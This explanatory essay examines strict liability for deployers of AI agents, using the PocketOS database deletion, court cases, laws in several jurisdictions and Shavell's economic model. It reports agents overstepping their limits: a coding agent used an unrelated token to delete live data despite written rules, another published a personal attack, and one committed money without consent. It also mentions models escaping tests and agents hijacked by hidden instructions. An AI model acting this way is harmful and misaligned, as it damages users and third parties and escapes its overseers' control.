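# Does strict deployer liability make AI agents safer or just scarcer?

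## What would it mean to hold an AI agent's deployer strictly liable?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. A company might use one to repair software, order stock or handle complaints. Strict deployer liability makes whoever deploys such an agent pay for the harm it does to others, however careful they were. Economists have argued about the same kind of rule for trucks, railways and factories since the early 1970s. Their question also applies to agents, namely whether a company that must pay for every accident runs its agents more carefully or just runs fewer of them.

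### One deletion, three kinds of loss

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a commercial programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a test area, separate from the live system, when it ran into login details that did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, a command to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live data and its backups, which were stored on the same volume. The newest copy Crane could get was three months old.

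On Saturday morning renters arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, put the outage at more than 30 hours. The data then came back, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway had kept separate disaster backups off site. The final losses were mostly time and labour, and accounts from the first weekend, including Crane's, make the accident look worse than it turned out to be.

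PocketOS was the deployer here, the company or person that puts an agent to work and decides its tasks, permissions and supervision. It lost days of work and went a weekend without three months of its records. Its customers, the rental firms, had their Saturday disrupted, and some of the newer ones were missing from the restored database while the payment system kept billing them. The renters at the counter were third parties, people with no contract with the deployer or the developer. The developer is the company that builds the model (Anthropic) or the agent product (the firm behind Cursor). Crane's post includes no figure for any of these losses.

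*Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a Harvard University teaching essay, gives an example that shows why the three are worth distinguishing. A chimney has a one-in-a-hundred chance of throwing a spark that does $10,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $100. A spark-catcher costs $80. If the sparks would land on the homeowner's own roof, the homeowner buys the device without any prompting from a court. If the wind carries them to the neighbour's roof, the homeowner saves $80 by doing nothing, unless the law makes the homeowner pay for the fire damage.

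PocketOS, as the deployer, bore its own losses directly. The rental firms' losses are an intermediate case, because the firms pay PocketOS and can bargain over refunds and guarantees, or leave. The renters are third parties, like the neighbour, and as far as Crane's account goes they suffered delay and confusion. The first account of the case drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, but the case contains rather little of the loss that strict liability is meant to shift. A clearer example of such loss came that summer, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests and breached other organisations, as Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*.

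The chimney example also assumes that the homeowner knows about the sparks, whereas Crane didn't know about the risk. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News afterwards. His company stood to lose its whole business, yet it left a very powerful token where the agent could find it. This is one accident at one small firm, but it is evidence against assuming that whoever bears a loss will guard against it. Liability influences a deployer the same way its own losses do, through what it expects beforehand.

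### What the deployer can change

Strict liability gives a deployer a reason to change the choices it controls. A deployer picks the agent's tasks, and PocketOS had been fairly prudent in this, assigning routine work in a test area. The deployer also sets permissions, which determine the files, accounts and commands the agent can use. It arranges supervision, for instance by requiring a person to approve every deletion. It can test the agent on a system that isn't connected to anything valuable. And it decides whether to use an agent for the job at all.

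The permissions failed at PocketOS, and the company and Railway disagree about how much of that was PocketOS's doing. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He wrote that every Railway token carried full authority and that nothing on the screen warned him. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens did exist, down to a single project, but that the easiest way to set one up produced a token with more access than the work required. PocketOS had also written safety rules into the project's settings, but the agent ran the command anyway. Crane sensibly concluded that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

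PocketOS could not have taken some of the easiest precautions itself. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deletions sent directly to its programming interface, as the agent's was, took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to those deletions within days. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues more generally that developers are usually best placed to reduce risk, since they choose the training data, the model's design and its safeguards. He would hold users accountable in proportion to their ability to make an informed decision about deployment. PocketOS is hard to judge by that standard because it could have kept the token off the machine but had no good reason to think it needed to.

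### Four rules about who pays

Suppose a marketing firm uses an AI agent to collect prices from online shops, and the agent sends one shop so many requests that its website goes down for a day. The shop has never dealt with the firm.

Under negligence, the default rule, an injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. The marketing firm pays if it put no limit on the agent's requests, but not if it set a sensible limit that failed in a way no reasonable firm would have foreseen. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that a negligence claim in American courts generally requires a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages.

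Strict liability drops the question of breach. The marketing firm pays for the outage whether it set a limit or not.

Products liability makes a producer or seller pay for harm from a defective product, so it applies to the agent's developer and not to a deployer who merely uses the agent. The developer pays if the shop can show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a built-in cap on requests, would have prevented the outage. Liability is strict for manufacturing flaws, but Herbosch explains that most harmful AI outputs result from training, and courts usually treat those as design defects. They then ask whether the developer could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to asking whether it was negligent.

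The fourth rule is an employer's liability for its employees, which lawyers call vicarious liability. If a human employee of the marketing firm carelessly launches the flood of requests in the course of the job, the firm pays, even if it made no mistakes in hiring, training or supervising that employee. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* states that the employer "is answerable for the employee's negligent conduct".

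Strict deployer liability would be harsher than the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. An employer can be liable without being at fault, but normally only if the employee was at fault. If a careful employee brings down a shop's website through a glitch nobody could have spotted, neither the employee nor the employer owes anything. If an agent caused the same outage, a strictly liable firm would have to pay for it. Employers are also not liable for wrongs that employees commit outside the scope of employment, as Geistfeld (2024) notes, and a strict rule for agents would have no such exception unless its drafters wrote one in. A firm that replaced a clerk with an equally skilled agent would therefore face a larger legal bill for the same number of accidents. This gives firms a reason to prefer human staff, even for some tasks where the agent would have fewer accidents.

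Courts also cannot simply extend the employer's rule to software. An AI tool is not a person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be held liable. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that a British expert group, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, reached this conclusion for English law in 2026. Calling the software an "agent" does not bring it under agency law either. An agency relationship needs consent, fiduciary duties and a shared understanding between two legal persons, as *Operational Agency* (2026) points out, and software can supply none of these.

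A legislature could still apply the employer's rule to agents by asking whether a human who did what the agent did would have been careless. PocketOS's agent would fail that test, since a contractor who deleted a storage volume on a guess would plainly be negligent. The deployer would therefore be liable for that accident under either the employer's rule or full strict liability. The two rules differ when a careful person would also have made the mistake, or when the mistake is so unlike a human one that the comparison gives no clear answer.

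A fault-based rule also requires reassigning any blame that people would place on the AI. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, and about 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told all participants that an AI system cannot bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation, part of that blame moved to the victim or to the person who had prompted the system. The range is very wide, and online participants reading short scenarios are not a real jury. But if real jurors do anything similar, victims lose money under negligence that they would keep under strict liability, at least where strict liability does not reduce their compensation for their own share of the fault.

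### What the victim would still have to prove

Under strict liability, the shop need not prove that the deployer was careless, but it must still show that this agent caused the outage. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. At PocketOS the deletion passes that test easily, but so do the over-powerful token, the instant delete command and the backups on the same volume. A website owner faced with a flood of anonymous requests has a harder task, because the best evidence is probably in the deployer's own records. Herbosch stresses how much less victims know about these systems than developers and users do. His main worry about causation is whether the harm would have happened even with careful development and use. Strict liability mostly removes that question, but the victim must still trace the harm to a particular agent.

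The loss must also be of a kind the law recognises, and for software agents this may matter more than the choice between negligence and strict liability. Britain's existing strict liability for defective products, as Slaughter and May describe it, covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. The firm expects it to matter for AI mainly where the AI is part of a physical product such as a household appliance. It does not cover a day of lost sales or a renter's wasted Saturday. If lawmakers copied that list into a rule for deployers, the rule would impose strict liability for harm caused by robots and delivery vehicles but not for much of the harm caused by coding and office agents.

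### Safer, scarcer, or both

A deployer facing these bills can raise its care level, meaning the precautions it takes each time it carries out the activity, or lower its activity level, meaning how much of the activity it carries out at all. The Harvard University essay gives the example of hunters, whose danger to hikers depends on how carefully they shoot and how often they hunt. For AI agents, care includes restricted tokens and human approval of deletions, while activity is the number of agents a company deploys and the number of tasks it gives them. After losing his database, Crane called only for more care, in the form of confirmation steps and restricted tokens. He said he would go on using AI every day: "I think you'd be stupid not to."

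The line between the two is blurry in one case, when a deployer requires a person to approve every step. That is a precaution, but it also means the deployer has gone back to running an assistant instead of an agent in the sense used here.

Courts applying negligence consider how carefully people act but rarely how much they do, largely because courts cannot tell how much hunting or trucking there should be. A haulage firm whose drivers take all reasonable care pays nothing for the collisions that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to send out another truck. Under strict liability, the firm pays for those collisions and drops trips that earn less than their expected accident costs. In the simplest version of the theory, the firm takes the same care under both rules, and strict liability changes only the number of trips. If that held for AI agents, strict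 deployer liability would make them scarcer but not safer.

"Safer" here means less expected harm per deployment, where a deployment is one agent put to one task, and expected harm is the chance of each accident multiplied by its cost, as in the $100 chimney example. "Scarcer" means fewer deployments. Either change can reduce total harm, so we can't tell from a drop in accidents alone which has happened. Harm per deployment can also fall because a new rule drives out only the most dangerous deployments, even if the remaining deployers take no extra precautions. A fair test is to compare harm per deployment for the same kind of task before and after the rule.

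Scarcity is a gain when the lost deployments would have been worth less to society as a whole than the harm they could be expected to do. It can be a loss when they would have produced an external benefit, a gain to people whom the deployer cannot charge. For example, an agent might look for security flaws in free software that thousands of companies use. Its deployer would have to pay for all the damage if the agent crashed a system along the way, but would earn little or nothing from the break-ins it prevented, and so might reasonably switch it off.

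## Who pays today when an AI agent causes harm?

In most places, liability law does not yet give the company with the bug-hunting agent a reason to switch it off. In the United States, Canada and most of Europe, a deployer generally owes a third party nothing for a crash it took reasonable care to avoid. Lawmakers there have made developers' liability stricter or stopped defendants from blaming the software, but a deployer's liability still depends on fault. Since March 2026, however, Vietnam has required deployers of high-risk AI to pay for harm even when they were not at fault.

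### An airline's chatbot and a programmer's blog

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

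Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

The case is a weaker precedent for strict liability than it may seem. Rivers decided it as negligent misrepresentation, so he had to find that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care. Moffatt was also a customer, the chatbot only answered questions, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. But Rivers required little proof of carelessness. Air Canada had told him nothing about how its chatbot worked, and he more or less inferred the lack of care from the wrong answer. If courts regularly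 did the same with agents, deployers would face something close to strict liability under negligence law. A deployer that produced test results and logs might do better, which is a reason to keep them.

Third parties have a harder time getting compensation. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog, and had not read the post before it went up. In a negligence claim, the maintainer would have to show that a reasonable operator would have checked the post and that the harm was foreseeable. Yao doubts that anyone can foresee exactly how an agent will cause harm. Other scholars reply that courts can ask more generally whether an unsupervised agent with a blog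 is likely to publish something harmful sooner or later. That seems the better question, since courts don't expect a haulage firm to foresee which cyclist its driver will hit. Yao accepts that it helps to establish a duty of care, but points out that courts would still have to decide how to divide the fault between operator and developer.

In the United States, a strict liability rule for deployers would have to exempt some defamatory statements written by AI agents. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least where the statement concerns a public matter.

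Court decisions about agents are still scarce. Yao tests a theory of liability on four incidents, and has to piece them together from complaints, court orders and press reports. In one, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned lawyers for filing precedents invented by ChatGPT, but they were not running an agent and no victim was suing them. In another, which never reached a court, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

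Two of the best-known rulings of 2025 were against developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her claim against the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's death. In several such suits, plaintiffs are now asking courts to treat chatbots as defective products, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued the company that supplies screening software, though the employers using it had rejected them. The judge accepted in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense, and in 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed for applicants nationwide.

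### California and Colorado

California's AB 316, as Yao describes it, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. The act, which has applied since January 2026, leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The marketing firm whose agent crashed a shop's website could not defend itself in a Californian court just by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could still do so by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

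Colorado's legislators addressed the division of fault in May 2026, when they replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those in employment or education. The old act, which never came into force, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the new law drops this duty, though existing discrimination law still applies.

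If someone sues over such a decision under Colorado's discrimination laws, the court must now divide fault between the deployer and the developer according to how much each was to blame. Suppose an employer uses a ranking tool that unlawfully marks down older applicants, and a court awards $100,000. If the employer was 60 percent at fault and the developer 40 percent, they owe $60,000 and $40,000. The developer owes a share only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. If an employer ranks applicants with software sold for planning shifts, the developer owes nothing under this provision.

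Nguyen and colleagues point out that deployers and developers are usually companies, which can settle by contract who will pay for what. Colorado has limited that freedom in these discrimination cases. A clause that makes one company cover liability for the other's conduct is generally void, though both may still buy insurance. A large developer therefore can't use its standard terms to shift its share of the liability to a small deployer.

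A different rule determines who bears the loss when one of the two cannot pay. Some American states apply joint and several liability, under which the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss in which the victim and a rich defendant are each 1 percent at fault and a defendant with little money is 98 percent at fault. The rich defendant may have to pay $99,000. Colorado's new act does not create joint and several liability, so if the developer has gone bankrupt, the applicant in the earlier example could be left $40,000 short. Nguyen and colleagues would extend joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Careless deployers would then risk owing much more, but careful ones would still owe nothing.

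None of this would have helped PocketOS's customers, because deleting a database isn't a decision about anyone's job or schooling. The act also gives victims no new right to sue. The state attorney general enforces the act's duties on notices and corrections, and until 2030 must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

### Europe's rule for producers

European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products put on the market after that date. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. The new one covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The producer pays for harm caused by a defect, and the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

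The victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. For AI this could be very hard, so the directive allows courts to order producers to disclose evidence. A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is at least likely. Producers keep some defences, including, in most countries, proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

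A deployer usually isn't a producer, but it becomes one if it sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it outside the original producer's control. Some companies give an agent new instructions, connect it to their payment system and let it issue refunds. Courts will presumably have to decide whether this is a substantial modification or ordinary use. If they rule that it is a substantial modification, many deployers will be strictly liable for defects even though no legislature decided they should be.

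Even then, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. A family could sue the agent's producer if the agent deleted their photographs, but PocketOS and the shop whose website went down could not.

For everything else, victims rely on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make those claims easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. It would have covered deployers but not made them strictly liable,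 because victims would still have had to show fault.

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI pay for harm regardless of fault and require them to carry insurance. Operators included anyone who controls the risk of running a system and benefits from it, which is roughly a deployer. The regulation would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. The Commission never proposed such a rule.

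National laws differ. In Germany, a third party normally has to prove that the deployer was at fault and harmed a protected interest such as health or property. Lost sales alone generally don't count. French courts hold the keeper of a thing liable for the damage it does, without proof of fault. Lawyers disagree about whether software can be a "thing" in someone's keeping. If it can, the keeper of an AI agent is already strictly liable in France, though the keeper might be the developer rather than the deployer.

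### Vietnam's rule for deployers

Vietnam has enacted strict deployer liability for high-risk AI systems. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A lawyer explains in Nam Dương's newspaper column *Exemption from compensation for damage arising from high-risk artificial intelligence systems* that the deployer must compensate the victim if a high-risk system causes damage, even when everyone managed, operated and used it according to the rules.

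The idea came from Vietnam's Civil Code, which already imposes liability without fault for "sources of extreme danger" such as motor vehicles, power lines and explosives. According to the news site VietNamNet, an earlier draft of the AI law put high-risk AI in the same category and would have made both providers and deployers pay regardless of fault. In the final text, the victim's claim is against the deployer alone, and the deployer can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to that. A large bank can probably negotiate such a clause, but a small firm that accepts a developer's standard terms may well have to pay the full amount itself. The law's article on liability has no equivalent of Colorado's ban on certain contract clauses.

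The rule covers only high-risk systems, which the law defines as those that can significantly damage life, health, national security or the legitimate rights and interests of people and organisations. An agent with access to other companies' data could be covered because of the risk to those rights and interests, but an ordinary coding assistant may well not be. Deployers are exempt if the victim intentionally caused all of the damage, and in emergencies or cases of force majeure.

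Another exception could matter more for agents. If an outsider breaks into a system or unlawfully interferes with it, the outsider pays, and the deployer or provider shares liability only if it was at fault for letting this happen. Attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads. If Vietnamese courts treat this as interference, the strict rule won't cover some of the accidents that agents are especially prone to. Victims will then have to prove that the deployer or provider was negligent, or find the attacker, which will often be impossible.

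### Bills in the United States

Most American liability proposals target developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the news site Transformer. The shop in the earlier example could then claim from the company that built the model rather than the marketing firm that ran it.

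The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. A deployer that substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it would be liable as if it were the developer, which resembles the European approach. Deployers that use the product as sold would mostly avoid liability under the bill.

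Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would instead protect developers from some civil suits if they publish enough information about their models. The protection would apply when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the models to serve clients. Those professionals would remain liable under the ordinary negligence standard.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, came closer to the employer's rule. It would have made developers strictly liable for harm to people who were not using the model, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. This would have applied only if the user neither intended the harm nor could have anticipated it.

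### Who actually gets sued

Developers are also the usual defendants in court. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026 by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND, draws on public databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, state laws, and the policy forms that insurers file with regulators. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits it covers, or 60 percent, concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that deployers "barely register in the data yet".

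The incidents differ from the lawsuits. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 (84 percent) involved misinformation or deepfakes (generated or altered images, audio or video of real people). Strict deployer liability would do little about most of these. Someone who fakes a voice to steal money is already liable for fraud, but is hard for the victim to find. Some plaintiffs have sued the developers instead. ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* reports that a class action filed in January accuses X.AI of letting its chatbot Grok produce sexualised images of women.

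These counts probably make deployers look safer than they are. Romanosky and Robinson caution that the incidents are not fully confirmed. Deepfakes of famous people make the news, while a firm whose agent wrecks a supplier's records has good reason to settle quietly. The databases also cover generative AI in general. Agents that act with little supervision have been widely used for only a short time, and lawsuits tend to come years after the harm.

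A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re is less reassuring for deployers. Gallagher Re counted more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, and found that companies using other firms' AI tools were carrying most of the risk, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The two studies evidently counted different things, and Gallagher Re's finding about risk largely concerns gaps in companies' insurance, so it doesn't show that deployers are the ones being sued. Gallagher Re also produced the report with Testudo, a company that sells insurance for this risk.

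Under American law, copyright owners do not have to prove that a copier was careless. That is part of the reason Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The copyright owners could also identify the defendant, the law sets minimum damages for each work, and a single class action covered half a million books. A shop that loses one day's sales to an unknown agent has none of these advantages, and a strict liability rule would only remove its need to prove fault.

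### One rule or several

Many legal scholars think the current rules can handle harm caused by AI agents. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares the problem of proving what an AI caused to medical malpractice, where courts have long had to judge whether a patient would have recovered anyway. He proposes some adjustments, including the quite large one of treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect rather than a matter of design. That would make developers strictly liable for many AI accidents.

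Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, would also rely mainly on ordinary tort law. They think scholars exaggerate how much it matters that nobody can see inside an AI system, because a court can judge whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a product's design was defective, without knowing how the software reached its decision. In their view, the harder choice is between one liability rule for all AI and several. They argue that it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, to treat all of it as a service subject to negligence, or to give all of it the kind of immunity that American websites have for what their users post. They would instead apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the use, the harm and the setting.

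Sorting liability by use fits existing law better than a single strict rule for every deployer would. Vietnam limits its rule to high-risk systems, Colorado's applies to discrimination, and the European directive leaves out business losses. Sorting by use works well for a self-driving car or a hiring tool, each of which does one job. But an office agent might repair code, email customers and order stock in the same day, and its deployer could face a different rule for each task. The deployer would have to estimate its likely liability for each one before deciding what to let the agent do.

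## When does strict liability bring more care, and when only fewer agents?

A deployer that has estimated its liability for a task can use the estimate to decide how much to spend on precautions and whether to give an agent the task at all. The economist Steven Shavell separated these decisions in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the source of the theory that strict liability and negligence produce equal care but different levels of activity. How much this difference matters for AI agents depends mostly on how dangerous an agent remains after its deployer has taken reasonable precautions.

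### Shavell's model

Suppose a company spends x dollars a year on precautions for each agent it deploys. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident costs a third party h dollars. Each deployment costs society x + p(x)h a year, the spending on care plus the expected harm. The best level of care minimizes this sum. It normally leaves some risk, because preventing the last few accidents would cost more than the accidents themselves. The notation comes from Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005); the 1980 article combines probability and harm in a single term.

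The best number of deployments also depends on x + p(x)h. If z is the number of deployments and b(z) is their total benefit to deployers, society's net gain is b(z) − z(x + p(x)h). Companies put agents to their most valuable uses first, so each further deployment adds less benefit than the last. More deployments are worth adding until the benefit of the next one falls to x + p(x)h, with x at its best level.

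With no liability, a company has no reason to spend anything on care to protect strangers, and it keeps adding agents as long as they earn anything. Under strict liability, it pays for care, x, and for expected harm, p(x)h. Its costs are then the same as society's, so it chooses the level of care and number of agents that are best for society.

Under negligence, suppose the court requires exactly the best level of care. A company that complies pays x and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it gains nothing by spending more. If it spends less, it becomes liable, and its care and expected damages together come to at least the minimum of x + p(x)h, which is more than the cost of complying. The company therefore takes the required care, as John Prather Brown proved in 1973. But it ignores the remaining harm, p(x)h, so it keeps adding agents until the benefit of one more is only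 x, and it runs too many.

Shavell assumes that people weigh risks by their average cost, that lawsuits cost nothing, and that it doesn't matter who ends up with the money. He also assumes that injurers can pay for the harm they do, though many small deployers could not. In the simplest version of his model, victims can do nothing to prevent accidents.

### A hundred agents

Suppose 100 companies are each deciding whether to run an agent that collects prices from online shops. The agent's yearly value to its deployer, after running costs, would be spread evenly from $0 to $20,000 across the companies. Very occasionally, an agent wrecks the systems of a shop that has no contract with the deployer, at a cost of $10 million. Each deployer can choose one of three levels of care.

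| Yearly cost of care | Yearly probability of an accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $2,000 | 0.03% | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| $6,000 | 0.01% | $1,000 | $7,000 |

The best choice is $2,000, which prevents $7,000 of expected harm. Going up to $6,000 would cost another $4,000 and prevent only $2,000 more. The three rules then have these results:

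| Rule | Care per agent | Agents running | Expected harm a year | Benefit after care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | 100 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Negligence | $2,000 | 90 | $270,000 | $540,000 |
| Strict liability | $2,000 | 75 | $225,000 | $562,500 |

With no liability, all 100 agents run without precautions, and the harm they do cancels their entire value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a more elaborate model and similarly predicts that as liability approaches zero, deployers cut checks on their agents to the minimum and run large numbers of them unmonitored.

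Under a negligence rule, the ten companies whose agents are worth less than $2,000 don't deploy them, because care would cost more than the agents earn. So even a negligence rule makes agents slightly scarcer. The other 90 companies deploy their agents and take care.

Under strict liability, an agent must earn at least $5,000 to cover the care and the expected damages. Companies therefore withdraw another 15 agents. These were worth $3,500 each on average but cost society $5,000 each, so society gains $1,500 per agent withdrawn, or $22,500 in total. This total excludes any external benefits.

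Most of the fall in harm comes from care. If all 100 companies had simply started spending $2,000 on precautions, expected harm would have dropped by $700,000. It drops by $775,000 under strict liability and by $730,000 under negligence. The additional $45,000 reduction under strict liability comes from having fewer agents, which is worthwhile in this case.

If the companies sell their agents' work, customers will bear much of the cost. Shavell gives the example of taxi drivers who become strictly liable to pedestrians. Competing drivers raise their fares by the expected cost of accidents, and people take fewer rides. Under negligence, fares don't include this cost, so people take too many rides.

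Switching from negligence to strict liability also transfers far more money than it creates. Deployers' yearly profits fall by $247,500, from $810,000 to $562,500, while shops no longer bear $270,000 of uncompensated losses. The net gain is $22,500, less than a tenth of either amount. Shavell deliberately leaves distribution out of his comparison, but distribution probably matters more to deployers and shops than efficiency does.

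Legal costs could easily cancel a gain of that size. Shavell's 2005 survey cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive. In the example, society would be no better off if strict liability cost $22,500 more a year to run than negligence, and that is only a tenth of the compensation strict liability would pay out. But it might not cost more, because although strict liability brings more claims, each is likely to be cheaper when nobody has to argue about whether the deployer took enough care.

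The example also assumes that the court picks the right standard. If it required $6,000 of care, companies would find it cheaper to spend $2,000 and pay for their accidents, for an expected total of $5,000. They would be legally negligent, but they would behave exactly as they do under strict liability.

### Agents that stay dangerous

The two rules differ by 15 agents because $3,000 of expected harm remains after reasonable care. If $2,000 of precautions removed nearly all the risk, almost the same number of agents would run under both rules.

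Suppose instead that the only available precaution costs $2,000 and cuts the probability of an accident from 0.1% to 0.07%. It is still worth taking, since it prevents $3,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, 90 agents run and do $630,000 of harm. Under strict liability, 55 run and do $385,000. The 35 agents that no longer run would have cost society an average of $3,500 more than they were worth, so strict liability brings a net gain of $122,500 over negligence, more than five times the gain in the previous example. About half of the total fall in harm now comes from having fewer agents.

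This is why Shavell thinks the choice of rule matters for blasting and for walking vicious dogs but hardly at all for mowing a lawn. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) he writes that most everyday activities probably carry little risk once people take due care.

It is hard to tell which group AI agents belong in. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar whom Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI failures come from behaviour nobody can yet predict or prevent. Precautions would do little to reduce harm from such systems, and the number in use would matter a lot. The PocketOS accident suggests the opposite for ordinary coding agents. A token with narrower permissions, a delay on deletions and backups stored elsewhere would have prevented nearly all of the loss, and none of these is burdensome. If that accident is typical, most of the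 benefit of strict liability will come from deployers taking more care, which a negligence rule could in principle also achieve.

Real agents also differ in how much loss they can cause. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for pricing insurance, argues that the same model can cause very different losses depending on the customer, the task and the assets it can reach. In the example, suppose an accident costs $3.3 million for half of the agents and $16.7 million for the other half, which keeps the average at $10 million. The best amount to spend on care is $2,000 for both groups, and under negligence 90 percent of each group runs. Under strict liability, 85 percent of the safer group runs but only 65 percent of the more dangerous one.

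The total is again 75 agents, but the average expected harm per agent has fallen from $3,000 to about $2,730, even though no deployer has taken extra care. A fair test therefore has to compare agents doing the same kind of work.

### Care and activity for an AI agent

The $2,000 in the example could pay for testing, tighter permissions, a person to approve risky steps, logs, or rollback (a way to undo mistakes). Most of these make an accident less likely, while rollback reduces the harm it does. If Railway's 48-hour delay had applied to the command that PocketOS's agent sent, the agent would have been just as likely to send it, but Crane could have reversed the deletion. Shavell's results hold for both kinds of precaution.

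Logs prevent few accidents directly, though they help a deployer notice that an agent is going wrong. Under strict liability they lose their value as proof of care, so a deployer has somewhat less reason to keep them.

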